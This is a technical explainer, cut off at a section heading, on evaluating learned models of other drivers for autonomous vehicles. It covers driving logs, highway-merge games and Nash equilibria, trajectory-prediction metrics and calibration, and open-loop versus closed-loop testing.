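# Evaluating learned models of other drivers: prediction accuracy and decision-making tests

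## The models, the logs and the two questions an evaluation can ask

Self-driving cars rely on models fitted to recordings of real traffic to anticipate what other road users will do, such as whether a pedestrian will step out or a driver will give way. Some models extrapolate patterns of movement, while others attribute preferences to drivers and compute what someone with those preferences would do. An evaluator can compare a model's forecasts with what recorded drivers went on to do, or can let a car act on the forecasts and judge how well it drives. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so it matters which test supports a claim that a model is good.

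A highway merge shows most of the difficulty. A car comes down an on-ramp while another travels roughly level with it in the right-hand lane. If both hold their speed, they will reach the same spot at the same time, and the ramp is about to end. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats this as a classic two-player problem, since the merging car often deals with a single nearby human driver who may or may not yield. Suppose the car on the ramp drives itself. This car is the *ego vehicle*, the one whose decisions we are studying, and it has to anticipate what the human driver in the lane will do.

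### What a driving log contains

A *driving log* is a data record of traffic that gives the position and movement of the road users in view at each fraction of a second, usually with a map of the lanes. Some logs come from sensors on a car driving through traffic. nuPlan, a collection of such logs for testing self-driving software, holds more than 1,300 hours of driving. According to *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), each nuPlan scenario includes a detailed map, a reference path for the ego vehicle, local speed limits, and boxes representing the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, each with a position, heading and velocity. Other logs come from drones. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, published recordings of a 600-metre stretch of highway with an entry lane, covering about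 four hours of traffic and some 12,000 car trajectories.

Logs also omit information that matters. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) points out that overhead cameras capture only a sequence of positions, from which researchers reconstruct speeds and accelerations. The cameras don't record the drivers' use of the pedals or their intentions. Each scene also happened only once, so if the driver in the right-hand lane braked to let the ramp car in, the log doesn't show what that driver would have done if the ramp car had hung back.

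### Predictor, planner and modes

Many self-driving systems divide the work among a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. The *predictor* takes the recent history of those objects, the road layout and the state of any traffic lights, and outputs possible future trajectories for the road users around the ego vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues, for instance, gave their predictors one second of history and had them forecast the next six. The *planner* then chooses the ego vehicle's trajectory. It typically looks for one that makes progress along the route without harsh movements, but the trajectory must also be physically possible for the car, stay on the road and keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users.

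Not every system separates prediction from planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys "end-to-end" systems, in which engineers train everything from sensor input to driving as a whole. Many of these systems still produce some forecast of the scene internally. If a system outputs no forecast of other drivers, an evaluator can compare only the ego vehicle's trajectory with the log.

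The merge has at least two possible futures, one in which the ramp car goes first and one in which the car in the lane does, so predicting a single future is not enough. Each distinct future is called a *mode*. Predictors usually give each mode a probability, such as 0.6 for the ramp car going first and 0.4 for the other order. Averaging the two modes would predict that the cars arrive side by side, an outcome both drivers want to avoid.

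An experiment with human drivers supports this. Siebinga and colleagues put nine pairs of participants in linked driving simulators. Each participant controlled the speed of one car approaching a shared merge point, and neither had right of way. When the cars started with no difference in position or speed, each went first about equally often. In five of the ten other starting arrangements, the same car went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, whoever was driving. The setting was artificial, since participants saw the road from above and could not steer, but the results suggest that a predictor should assign near-even odds in some merges and near-certainty in others.

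The modes predicted for different road users also have to be compatible. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) notes that many predictors forecast one road user at a time. If the ramp car goes first in its forecast and the lane car goes first in its own, combining the two produces a crash that neither forecast contained. A joint prediction avoids this by making each mode a future of the whole scene. Planners also differ in how they use the modes. Of the two that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, one keeps only the most probable mode and replans often. The other prepares separate plans for different modes and delays committing to one until the uncertainty clears.

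### Forecasting with and without the ego vehicle's plan

Deep neural networks dominate the prediction benchmarks. Most are *black-box predictors*. They learn from logs which futures tend to follow which pasts, without assuming that drivers want anything. As *INTERACT* (2026) points out, most existing models still forecast from history alone and leave out what the ego vehicle intends to do. In the merge, such a model gives the driver in the lane the same 40 per cent chance of going first whether the ego vehicle is about to accelerate hard or to brake, although that driver's choice depends on which it does.

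The remedy is to condition the prediction on the ego vehicle's plan. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes the straightforward version, in which the predictor takes the planned trajectory as an extra input. During training, the ego vehicle's recorded future trajectory serves as the plan. On the road, the system generates a set of candidate plans, runs the predictor on each and compares the predicted outcomes. The predictor may still be a black box that learns how drivers tend to respond, with no account of why. *INTERACT*, for example, presents a way to condition an existing neural predictor on a plan without retraining it.

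### Utilities, and the merge as a game

*Utility-based models* supply a reason. They treat each driver as someone who prefers some trajectories to others and picks the best one available. The *utility* of a trajectory is a number that stands for how much the driver favours it. (Much of the literature says "reward" instead.) The usual form, which *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) sets out, is a weighted sum:

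R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Each feature φ measures something about the drive, and each weight θ expresses how much the driver cares about it. In Geiger and Straehle's merging model, the features cover the distance between cars, deviation from the lane centre and from the driver's desired speed, acceleration, and overshooting the end of the lane. The modeller picks the features and learns the weights from the log through *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that search for the utility that best explains the recorded driving. The predicted trajectory is the one that maximises the learned utility.

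When two drivers merge, the best choice for each depends on what the other does. This makes the merge a *game* in the mathematical sense, which consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a utility for each player that depends on all the players' actions. *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) reduces the merge to one choice for each player, to lead or to follow. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the ramp car's utility comes first in each cell.

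| | Lane car leads | Lane car follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car leads** | −10, −10 (collision) | 2, 1 |
| **Ramp car follows** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 (both slow down) |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the ramp car leads and the lane car follows. The lane car's driver would fall from 1 to −10 by pushing ahead, and the ramp car would fall from 2 to 0 by hanging back as well, so neither has a reason to change. The same reasoning holds with the roles swapped. The game therefore has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice, one for each order of merging. (There is also a third, in which both drivers pick at random with fixed odds.)

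Real drivers choose whole trajectories, so Geiger and Straehle use *local* Nash equilibria as the modes of the prediction. In a local equilibrium, no driver gains by making a small change to their own trajectory. The game gives the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, which a separate neural network in their model estimates.

People may not maximise anything when they drive. The drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' simulator held their acceleration constant for stretches and changed it at a few key moments, which the researchers take as a sign that drivers do not continuously optimise expected utility. Geiger and Straehle also do not consider humans fully rational, but treat rationality as a useful approximation. Because an approximation can predict well, a good fit is weak evidence that the learned weights reflect what the driver cares about.

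### Two uses of a learned utility

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) distinguishes two applications of a learned utility: predicting another agent's behaviour, and creating an agent with the expert's preferences. In the merge, the first means computing how the driver in the lane will respond if the ego vehicle accelerates. The second means the ego vehicle maximises a utility learned from human drivers. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposes the second application, extracting what human drivers optimise and assigning it to autonomous vehicles. A game can combine the two, since a self-driving car in the game pursues its own utility while accounting for how other drivers, who pursue theirs, will respond.

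A utility needs separate tests for predicting other drivers and for serving as the ego vehicle's own objective. A utility that describes hurried commuters perfectly, including their taste for small gaps, is ideal for anticipating them but a poor objective for the ego vehicle to pursue. Two utilities can also predict the same behaviour but lead the ego vehicle to different decisions. Changing the collision payoff in the table from −10 to −100 leaves the two definite equilibria where they were, so both versions give the same two merging orders. But if the ego vehicle adopts the ramp car's utility as its own objective, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the other driver will not yield, leading is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 under the first version and 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 under the second. Following is worth 0.05 under both, so the ego vehicle goes under the first version and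 waits under the second. An evaluator who checked only the predicted merging orders could not tell the two utilities apart.

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on how the model is used. If the model is used to anticipate other drivers, the evaluator needs to know how they respond to the ego vehicle's actions, including actions the human in the recording did not take. If the model is used as the ego vehicle's objective, the evaluator needs a standard from outside the model, because a car that maximises a bad utility will score very well by that utility.

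### Reproducing drivers, and choosing well

We can ask two questions about any model of other drivers. Does it reproduce what drivers did, and does a car that relies on it make good decisions?

*Open-loop evaluation* answers the first question. The predictor receives the opening of a recorded merge and outputs its forecast, and the evaluator compares the forecast with the rest of the recording, usually as a distance in metres. Nothing in the scene changes in response to the output. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner acts on the forecast, a simulator moves the ego vehicle a fraction of a second ahead, and the predictor runs again on the new scene. This repeats until the drive ends, and the evaluator scores the drive. nuPlan's score, for example, runs from 0 to 1, combines progress, comfort and safety margins, and drops to 0 for any scenario in which the ego vehicle causes a collision.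 If the evaluator knows how the simulated drivers behave, they can also measure *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the model instead of making the best choice.

Even when the ego vehicle is tested in closed loop, the other road users may not react to it. Under *log replay*, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this method so that every predictor would face identical traffic. If the human on the ramp merged behind a car in the lane but the planner merges ahead of it, the replayed car keeps coming as if the space in front were empty. A driver model can control the other cars instead, but then the result depends on that model. *DriveE2E* (2025) keeps log replay for realism and lists instability and unrealistic behavior among the possible drawbacks of reactive models.

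Researchers often want to know whether a model leads to good decisions but measure its prediction accuracy instead, because open-loop tests are fast and exactly repeatable. Geiger and Straehle say that their prediction task is also a proxy for decision making. Guan and colleagues, writing about systems that plan the ego vehicle's trajectory, give structural reasons why such a proxy can fail. An open-loop test covers only the situations that the human driver got into, whereas a car acting on its own plans drifts into others. It penalises a good merge behind the lane car if the human merged ahead. Other drivers in the test never react to the ego vehicle's choice. The closed-loop result depends on the controller and the simulated physics, which an open-loop score leaves out.

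How closely open-loop results track closed-loop driving depends on the score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving systems that had undergone both kinds of test. Across seven systems, the distance between planned and human trajectories had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since less error should mean better driving, but this one is far from statistically significant. The system with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. A different open-loop score, which checks the planned trajectory for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a much stronger correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, the system ranked third on that score came fifth in closed loop, which the researchers attributed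 to overcautious driving. Both samples are small, and the figures concern plans for the ego vehicle, not forecasts of what other people will do. The most direct evidence on predictors comes from Bouzidi and colleagues, who connected several of them to planners and found that higher open-loop accuracy did not always go with better driving.

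## Scoring predictions against recorded trajectories

In an open-loop test, the evaluator splits each recorded scene into an earlier and a later part and scores the predictor's forecast against the later part. Most published results use Argoverse 2 or the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose rules are typical of such tests.

### Choosing and splitting the scenes

Ordinary traffic makes a poor test because most cars hold their lane and speed. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, therefore built the Waymo collection by searching a far larger body of driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. They wrote the search conditions by hand, such as two road users crossing paths within a certain time gap. *Argoverse 2* (2023) instead gave each track points for sharp turns, hard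 braking, dense surroundings or a path across the ego vehicle's route, and centred its 250,000 scenes on high-scoring tracks.

The selection rule determines which scenes the final average covers, so the evaluator should fix it before seeing any results. In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) chose 1,400 test scenes before looking at the final predictions, using only the map and the motion before the cut.

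Researchers then divide the scenes into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Argoverse 2 splits its scenes at random into 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and Waymo uses 70, 15 and 15. Waymo keeps the futures of its test scenes secret and, according to its *Motion Prediction* page, limits entrants to three submissions every 30 days, which makes it hard to tune a model to the test set by trial and error. A weakness of random splits is that the same cities appear in the training and test sets, so the test covers new moments on familiar kinds of road.

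The evaluator must also set the *history*, which is how much of the past the predictor receives, and the *horizon*, which is how far ahead it must predict. Argoverse 2 uses five seconds of history and a six-second horizon, while Waymo uses about one second of history and an eight-second horizon. Errors grow quickly with the horizon. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple network to predict pairs of interacting vehicles, its average error was 0.65 metres over three seconds and 3.81 metres over eight. A short horizon can also end before two merging drivers have settled who goes first.

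The history in these collections may be cleaner than the data a car has on the road. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks with offline software that could use the whole recording, including the frames after the cut, to locate each object. A predictor that does well on such tracks may do worse on the noisier output of a car's own perception system.

### Baselines

A score in metres is hard to interpret without a baseline. The standard one is *constant velocity*, which assumes that everyone continues in the same direction at the same speed. On Argoverse 2, its predictions for vehicles are off by an average of 17.44 metres after six seconds. On the older Argoverse 1, with a three-second horizon, the figure was 7.89 metres, slightly better than a method that looked up similar past trajectories and used the map. If constant velocity predicts almost as accurately as a neural network,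 the scenes are probably too easy to show what the network has learned.

Versions of the model with fewer inputs are also useful baselines because they show which inputs matter. Ettinger and colleagues had a network make six guesses per vehicle and scored the best one. With only the vehicle's own past as input, the average error was 2.63 metres. Adding the road map reduced it to 1.54 metres, and adding interactions between road users reduced it to 1.36. Adding traffic lights reduced it by only another two centimetres.

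A baseline should get as many guesses as the model it is compared with. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a constant-velocity baseline on nuPlan and found an average final error of 7.85 metres. They then made six guesses by varying the turning rate, acceleration and braking. The best guess had an error of 4.32 metres, which reduced the error by nearly half without any learning. Five of their six neural predictors, also with six guesses, had errors between 1.23 and 1.46 metres.

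### Distance scores, with an example

Write yₜ for the recorded position of a road user at time step t, ŷₜ for the predicted position, and T for the number of steps up to the horizon. The *average displacement error* (ADE) and the *final displacement error* (FDE) of one predicted trajectory are

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. When a predictor outputs K modes, the usual scores take the best one:

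minADE_K = min over k of ADEₖ  and  minFDE_K = min over k of FDEₖ

The evaluator then averages over all road users in the test set. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) specifies that if a predictor outputs more than K modes, only the K most probable count.

In the recording of the highway merge, the driver in the right-hand lane holds a steady 20 metres per second and goes first. The predictor outputs two modes, and the table gives invented distances travelled along the lane, in metres.

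| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recording** | 20 | 40 | 60 | | |
| **Mode A: goes first (probability 0.4)** | 20.5 | 41 | 61.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Mode B: yields (probability 0.6)** | 19 | 36 | 51 | 4.67 | 9 |

With K = 2, minADE is 1.0 and minFDE is 1.5, both from mode A. With K = 1, only mode B counts because it is more probable, so minADE is 4.67 and minFDE is 9.

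The *miss rate* is the share of road users for whom none of the K modes ends close enough to the recording. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 metres, so the example counts as a hit with two modes and a miss with one. Waymo sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, because a car two metres behind its predicted position is less surprising than one in the wrong lane. Its limits also depend on how far ahead the prediction reaches and on the road user's initial speed. They are half as wide for speeds below 1.4 metres per second as for speeds above 11.

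### What best-of-K scoring leaves out

MinADE and minFDE do not depend on the probabilities assigned to the modes. The predictor in the example wrongly assigned a higher probability to the driver yielding, but its two-mode score would be the same if it had given mode A a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. A planner that uses only the most probable mode would have planned for a gap that did not open.

Best-of-K scoring also rewards spreading the guesses. Suppose the lane driver could be anywhere between 45 and 63 metres along the road after three seconds. With six guesses at 46.5, 49.5, 52.5, 55.5, 58.5 and 61.5 metres, every position in that range is within 1.5 metres of a guess. The miss rate is zero, although the guesses contain no information about where in the range this driver will be.

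Scoring only the best of several guesses has a large effect on real scores. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports that QCNet, a widely used neural predictor, has a final error on the Argoverse 2 test set of 1.29 metres for the best of six guesses and 4.30 metres for its single most probable guess. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept falling as they increased the number of guesses, an improvement they call artificial.

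Benchmarks use two main remedies. Argoverse 2 ranks entries by *brier-minFDE*, which *SHARP* (2026) defines as minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the mode that came closest. In the merge example, p is 0.4, so the score is 1.5 + 0.6² = 1.86. Raising p to 0.6 would lower the score to 1.66. The penalty never exceeds 1, so giving the closest mode zero probability adds no more to the score than another metre of error.

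Waymo ranks entries by *soft mAP*, a form of mean average precision. The evaluator sorts all the predictions in the test set by confidence. A prediction is a hit if it ends close enough to the recorded position not to count as a miss and no more confident prediction for the same road user does so. Working down the list, the evaluator tracks how many of the predictions so far are hits and how many road users have one, and combines the two into a score between 0 and 1. Waymo calculates this score separately for eight shapes of path, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, and averages the results. A wrong prediction lowers the score more if it is near the top of the list, so Ettinger and colleagues argue that the score measures how good the confidences are. However, only the order of the confidences affects the score, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. Soft mAP therefore cannot show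 whether predictions given 60 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time.

These scores also favour different sets of guesses. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) point out in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that minFDE favours several guesses close together where the road user will probably be, since one of them may land very near the recording. Soft mAP favours guesses further apart, because it gives no credit for a second guess inside the same limits. They trained a single model and picked its six guesses in two ways. On the Waymo test set, the model had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of 0.165 when they picked for minFDE, and 1.33 metres and 0.502 when they picked for soft mAP. Each method gave the best result in their comparison on its own score, but picking for minFDE gave by far the worst soft mAP. A leaderboard position therefore depends partly on how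 the entrant chose which guesses to submit.

### Likelihood and calibration

A fuller test scores everything the predictor outputs, including its probabilities and how sure it is of each position. Many predictors give each mode as a cloud of possible positions around a central path. Let πₖ be the probability of mode k and pₖ(y) the density that its cloud gives to the recorded future y. The *negative log-likelihood* is

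NLL = −log Σₖ πₖ pₖ(y)

and lower is better. In the merge, take only the position after three seconds and let each cloud be a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Mode A's density at the recorded 60 metres is about 0.15 and mode B's is close to zero, so the NLL is −log(0.4 × 0.15), or about 2.8. With a probability of 0.6 on mode A it would be 2.4, and with 0.01 it would be 6.5. The score also punishes false precision. If the clouds had a standard deviation of half a metre, mode A's centre would still be only 1.5 metres off, but the NLL would rise from 2.8 to 5.6.

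NLL depends on the units, the horizon and the number of time steps included, so two values are comparable only under identical settings. Definitions also vary. Bouzidi and colleagues use minNLL, which takes the likelihood under the best of the K modes and so restores some of the leniency of best-of-K scoring.

A predictor is *calibrated* if outcomes to which it gives a probability of 40 per cent happen about 40 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which predicted mode happened, such as choosing the one whose endpoint is nearest to the recorded endpoint. The evaluator then groups all the modes by stated probability and counts how often the modes in each group happened. Plotting observed frequency against stated probability gives a *reliability curve*, which lies on the diagonal for a calibrated predictor. The *expected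 calibration error* is the average gap between observed frequency and stated probability, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose a predictor faces 500 merges and each time assigns a probability of 0.8 to one merging order and 0.2 to the other. If the favoured order happens in 350 of them, outcomes given 0.8 occurred 70 per cent of the time and outcomes given 0.2 occurred 30 per cent of the time. The calibration error is 0.1, and the predictor is overconfident. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review that calls distance scores insufficient by themselves, recommends checks of this kind. They also work for positions, since a region predicted to contain the road user with 90 per cent probability should contain the recorded position in about nine scenes out of ten.

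Good calibration alone does not show that a predictor is useful. If the ramp car goes first in half of all merges, a predictor that always gives even odds is perfectly calibrated, but it misses the merges in which the starting positions almost determine the order. A predictor can also be calibrated on average while being underconfident on empty roads and overconfident at merges, where calibration matters more, so it helps to draw a separate calibration curve for each type of scene.

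Knoche and colleagues tested calibration indirectly by using each model's own probability distribution to compute the six endpoints that should give the lowest expected minFDE. If the distribution is accurate, these endpoints should improve the score. The score for MTR, another neural predictor, fell from 1.24 to 1.06 metres. The score for a version of QCNet rose from 1.34 to 2.96, which exposed poor calibration that its ordinary score had not revealed. The researchers traced the problem to curves, where QCNet described its uncertainty along the car's old heading and had to overstate it to compensate.

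### Scoring two cars together

All the scores so far evaluate each road user separately, which researchers call *marginal* scoring. It cannot detect when separate forecasts combine to predict a collision. Suppose the recording shows the ramp car going first and the lane car yielding. A predictor gives the ramp car a 0.6 chance of going first and, in a separate forecast, gives the lane car a 0.55 chance of going first. If each car also has one mode that matches its recording exactly, both have a minADE of zero. But each car's most probable mode is to go first, and if both do, they crash. A planner that treated the forecasts as independent would put the chance of that crash at 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, higher than for any other combination.

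*Joint* scoring applies to predictors whose modes are futures of the whole scene. The evaluator averages the errors of all road users within a mode before picking the best:

joint minADE_K = min over k of (1/A) Σᵢ ADEᵢₖ

where A is the number of road users and ADEᵢₖ is the error for road user i in mode k. Suppose a predictor offers two joint modes, one in which both cars go first and one in which both hang back, and that a trajectory with the wrong order is 6 metres off on average. Each car matches its recording in one of the modes, so the marginal score is still zero. The joint score is 3 metres, because each mode gets one car right and the other wrong.

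Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* benchmark applies this rule to pairs of interacting road users, counting a prediction as a hit only if a single joint mode is close enough for both. The benchmark also reports an *overlap rate*, the share of cases in which the most confident joint prediction has one road user colliding with another. The crash in the example would count directly toward this rate.

Whether it helps to train a predictor on pairs of interacting vehicles, rather than on each vehicle separately, depends on how far ahead it predicts. Ettinger and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same simple network. At three seconds, both versions had a joint error of 0.65 metres. At eight seconds, the joint error was 4.16 metres for the version trained on separate vehicles and 3.81 metres for the one trained on pairs.

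Wang tested whether the pairing of futures affects a planner's choices. The predictor output joint modes, each combining a future for the ego vehicle with a future for the surrounding traffic. Wang broke the learned pairing by combining every learned ego future with every learned traffic future, with weights that left each road user's own forecast, and therefore every marginal score, unchanged. A simple planner still chose a different trajectory in 3.0 per cent of cases, and in 8.1 per cent when it gave more weight to the modes closest to the trajectory it was considering. The changed choices were not clearly better or worse when compared with the recorded traffic. Wang also notes that breaking the pairing made the forecasts less concentrated, so the effect of losing the pairing is hard to separate from the effect of lower concentration. The experiment shows that forecasts with the same marginal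 scores can lead to different decisions, but it leaves open whether the learned pairing improves those decisions.

### Testing on another dataset

A model can learn patterns specific to one dataset, including its cities, its sensors and the way its engineers drew the maps. Testing the model on a dataset not used in training can reveal this. The developers of Argoverse 2 trained a neural predictor called WIMP on each version of their dataset and tested it on both. On Argoverse 2, the model trained there had a minFDE of 2.91 metres, against 6.82 for the one trained on Argoverse 1. On Argoverse 1, the model trained there had a minFDE of 1.14 metres, against 2.05 for the one trained on Argoverse 2. Part of the gap on Argoverse 2 arose because the model trained on Argoverse 1, which covers only three seconds of future, had to predict six.

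Such mismatches are common, and an evaluator should remove as many as possible before attributing errors to the model. Yao's dissertation converts Argoverse 2 and Waymo to a common format and uses the same prediction task for both, with a 4.1-second horizon. Yao concludes that testing on held-out scenes from the training dataset may not show how well a model generalises. Recent work continues to test predictors across datasets. *MoCAR* (2026), for instance, takes a predictor trained on Argoverse 2 and scores it on Argoverse 1 without further training.

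Training on several datasets seems to help. Bouzidi and colleagues combined four, including Argoverse 2 and Waymo, and tested on nuPlan. The minADE of their most accurate predictor, Wayformer, rose from 0.50 metres on held-out scenes like those in training to 0.57 on nuPlan, and MTR's rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Both increases are much smaller than in the WIMP experiment, but the models and datasets differ too much to attribute all of the improvement to the extra training data.

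### Where the leaderboards stand

The two main benchmarks differ enough that a result on one says little about the rank a model would have on the other.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion |
|---|---|---|
| **History and horizon** | 5 s and 6 s | about 1 s and 8 s |
| **Road users to predict** | one per scene, or several jointly | up to eight per scene, or two jointly |
| **Modes allowed** | 6 | 6 |
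| **Main ranking score** | brier-minFDE (lower is better) | soft mAP (higher is better) |

Progress on Argoverse 2 has slowed to gains of a few hundredths. The best entry in a list from December 2022 had a brier-minFDE of 1.92. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports 1.87 for a single model, with a minFDE of 1.26 metres and a miss rate of 14 per cent. On the version that scores predictions for several road users jointly, *IMR* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.06 over QCNeXt, the previous best.

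Scores on Waymo's benchmark have risen more. The model that Knoche and colleagues published in July reached a soft mAP of 0.502, compared with 0.480 for the best earlier entry in their comparison, which combined several models. They excluded entries that used extra training data or laser scans. Their model's minFDE was 1.03 metres, two centimetres lower than the previous best. Waymo's leaderboards remain open, although its *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026.

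Gaps of this size are typical. Bouzidi and colleagues noted in 2025 that less than 15 centimetres of prediction error separated the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and 8 centimetres the top 20 on Waymo. A car is about two metres wide, so a planner would probably benefit little from a uniform improvement of a few centimetres. But an average gap of 15 centimetres could also come from a difference of 15 metres in one scene out of a hundred and no difference in the rest. An evaluator comparing two close entries should look at where their errors differ and resample the test scenes to see whether the gap could be chance. Retraining each model from several random starting points would also help, since training the same network twice gives slightly different scores.

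### What a good score establishes

A good open-loop score is evidence that a model predicts accurately in scenes like those the evaluator sampled, when drivers behave as the recorded ones did. If the test allowed six guesses, the score measures only the accuracy of the best one. The motion-prediction survey by Wang and colleagues stresses that even a large dataset captures only a narrow part of the behaviour on real roads. The score is also not direct evidence of how others will respond to an ego vehicle that merges more boldly than the recorded cars did.

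Even within the sampled population, an average can hide large errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose one test scene in a hundred is a contested merge. Predictor A has an average error of 0.50 metres on the easy scenes and 6 metres on the merges, or 0.555 metres overall. Predictor B has an average error of 0.55 metres on the easy scenes and 2 metres on the merges, or 0.565 metres overall. Predictor A scores better on the benchmark even though its error on merges is three times as large.

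Choosing harder scenes or reporting scores by category reduces this dilution, but the categories have to fit the purpose. Waymo's eight path shapes keep the many straight paths from obscuring results for the few U-turns, but they do not separate a lane driver who yields from one who goes first, because both drive straight on. Grouping by object type raises a similar problem. *Argoverse 2* finds much smaller errors for pedestrians than for vehicles because pedestrians move slowly, and warns that a small error for a pedestrian can be more critical than a large one for a car. One response is to weight errors by their effect on the ego vehicle's plan.

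Merges and crossings are better categorized by when the two road users would reach the point where their paths meet. Bouzidi and colleagues estimated each arrival time by dividing distance to that point by current speed, and kept scenes in which the two times came within three seconds of each other at some moment. A ramp car 60 metres away at 20 metres per second and a lane car 75 metres away at 25 would both arrive in three seconds, so their merge qualifies. The researchers picked 50 such scenes from nuPlan and scored the predictors at every time step while a planner drove the ego vehicle. Wayformer's minADE was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.57 on the general nuPlan test, and MTR's was 0.94, compared with 0.64. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the harder scenes, though the planner's own driving may have added to it. The general test had already excluded the most trivial cases,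 but its average errors were still about a third lower than those in the selected scenes.

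## A highway merging model tested on prediction and on a decision

The *trajectory game learner*, which Geiger and Straehle built to predict highway merges, was an early model to go through both kinds of test. They scored its predictions on 48 recorded merges, which produced error figures that can be compared with those of other models. They then gave it a decision that none of the recordings contained, in which a self-driving car has to brake for a fault while another car comes down the ramp. This test produced two diagrams, which they judged sensible.

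### From past motion to a set of equilibria

In the model, a small neural network takes the recent trajectories of both cars and outputs the parameters of each driver's utility. A solver then finds the local equilibria that serve as the modes of the prediction, and another network estimates their probabilities from the same trajectories.

A driver's utility is minus the sum of these penalties over the time steps of the prediction:

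| Term | Penalty at each time step |
|---|---|
| **Distance between cars** | θ_dist / (gap + ζ), for each car and the next one in its lane |
| **Lane centre** | θ_cen × (distance from lane centre)² |
| **Desired speed** | θ_vel × (speed − desired speed)² |
| **Sideways speed** | θ_side × (sideways speed)² |
| **Acceleration** | θ_acc × (acceleration)² |
| **End of lane** | θ_end × distance driven past the end of the lane |

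The constant ζ keeps the distance penalty finite when two cars are in the same place. In the experiments, the desired speed counted only in the last six time steps and the lane centre only in the last one, because this worked best.

The distance penalty is the same for both drivers, while every other penalty depends only on the driver's own trajectory. Geiger and Straehle define a general class of games with this structure, in which driver i's utility has three parts:

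uᵢ = u_common(all trajectories) + u_own,i(driver i's trajectory) + u_other,i(the other drivers' trajectories)

The last part covers anything driver i likes or dislikes about other people's driving but cannot change by driving differently. It has no effect on driver i's choices, and the merging game leaves it out. Any game of this form has a *potential function*, a single quantity that tracks every driver's incentives:

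ψ = u_common + u_own,1 + u_own,2 + …

When one driver changes trajectory and the others do not, ψ changes by exactly as much as that driver's utility. Suppose the ramp car has merged 10 metres ahead of the lane car, whose driver is travelling at a desired 20 metres per second. Let θ_dist be 100 and θ_vel be 1, ignore ζ, and count only the final moment. If the lane driver slows to 18 metres per second and the gap grows to 20 metres, the distance penalty falls from 10 to 5 and the speed penalty rises from 0 to 4. The lane driver gains 1, and so does ψ. (The two drivers together gain 6, because the ramp driver also benefits from the larger gap. Maximising ψ is therefore different from maximising the drivers' total utility.)

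At a peak of ψ, no driver can gain by slightly changing their own trajectory, so the peak is a local equilibrium. Mutually consistent choices can therefore be found by ordinary maximisation. But ψ has several peaks, because moving the lane car from behind the ramp car to in front of it means passing through a region where the cars nearly coincide and the penalty is high.

Geiger and Straehle handle this by dividing the possible joint trajectories into *subspaces*. Within a subspace, each car's lane at each time step is fixed, and so is the order of the cars in each lane. For two cars at an on-ramp, there is roughly one subspace for each combination of merging order and merging time. They prove that ψ is strictly concave on every subspace, so it has a single highest point there, which a standard optimiser will find. That point may lie on the edge of the subspace, for instance where merging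 slightly later would be better still. In that case, the mode may be an artefact of how they divided the space rather than an equilibrium.

To train the first network, the researchers need to know how the solver's answer a* shifts when the utility parameters θ change. The slope of ψ is zero at an interior peak, and this condition gives

∂a*/∂θ = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇ψ)/∂θ

where ∇ψ is the slope of ψ with respect to the trajectories and H is its matrix of second derivatives. A change in θ tilts the surface, and the curvature H determines how far the peak has to move for the slope to be zero again. Training can then adjust θ to bring the predicted trajectories closer to the recorded ones. The network estimates most of the parameters afresh for each scene, but training learns one value of θ_dist for all scenes.

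### The prediction test

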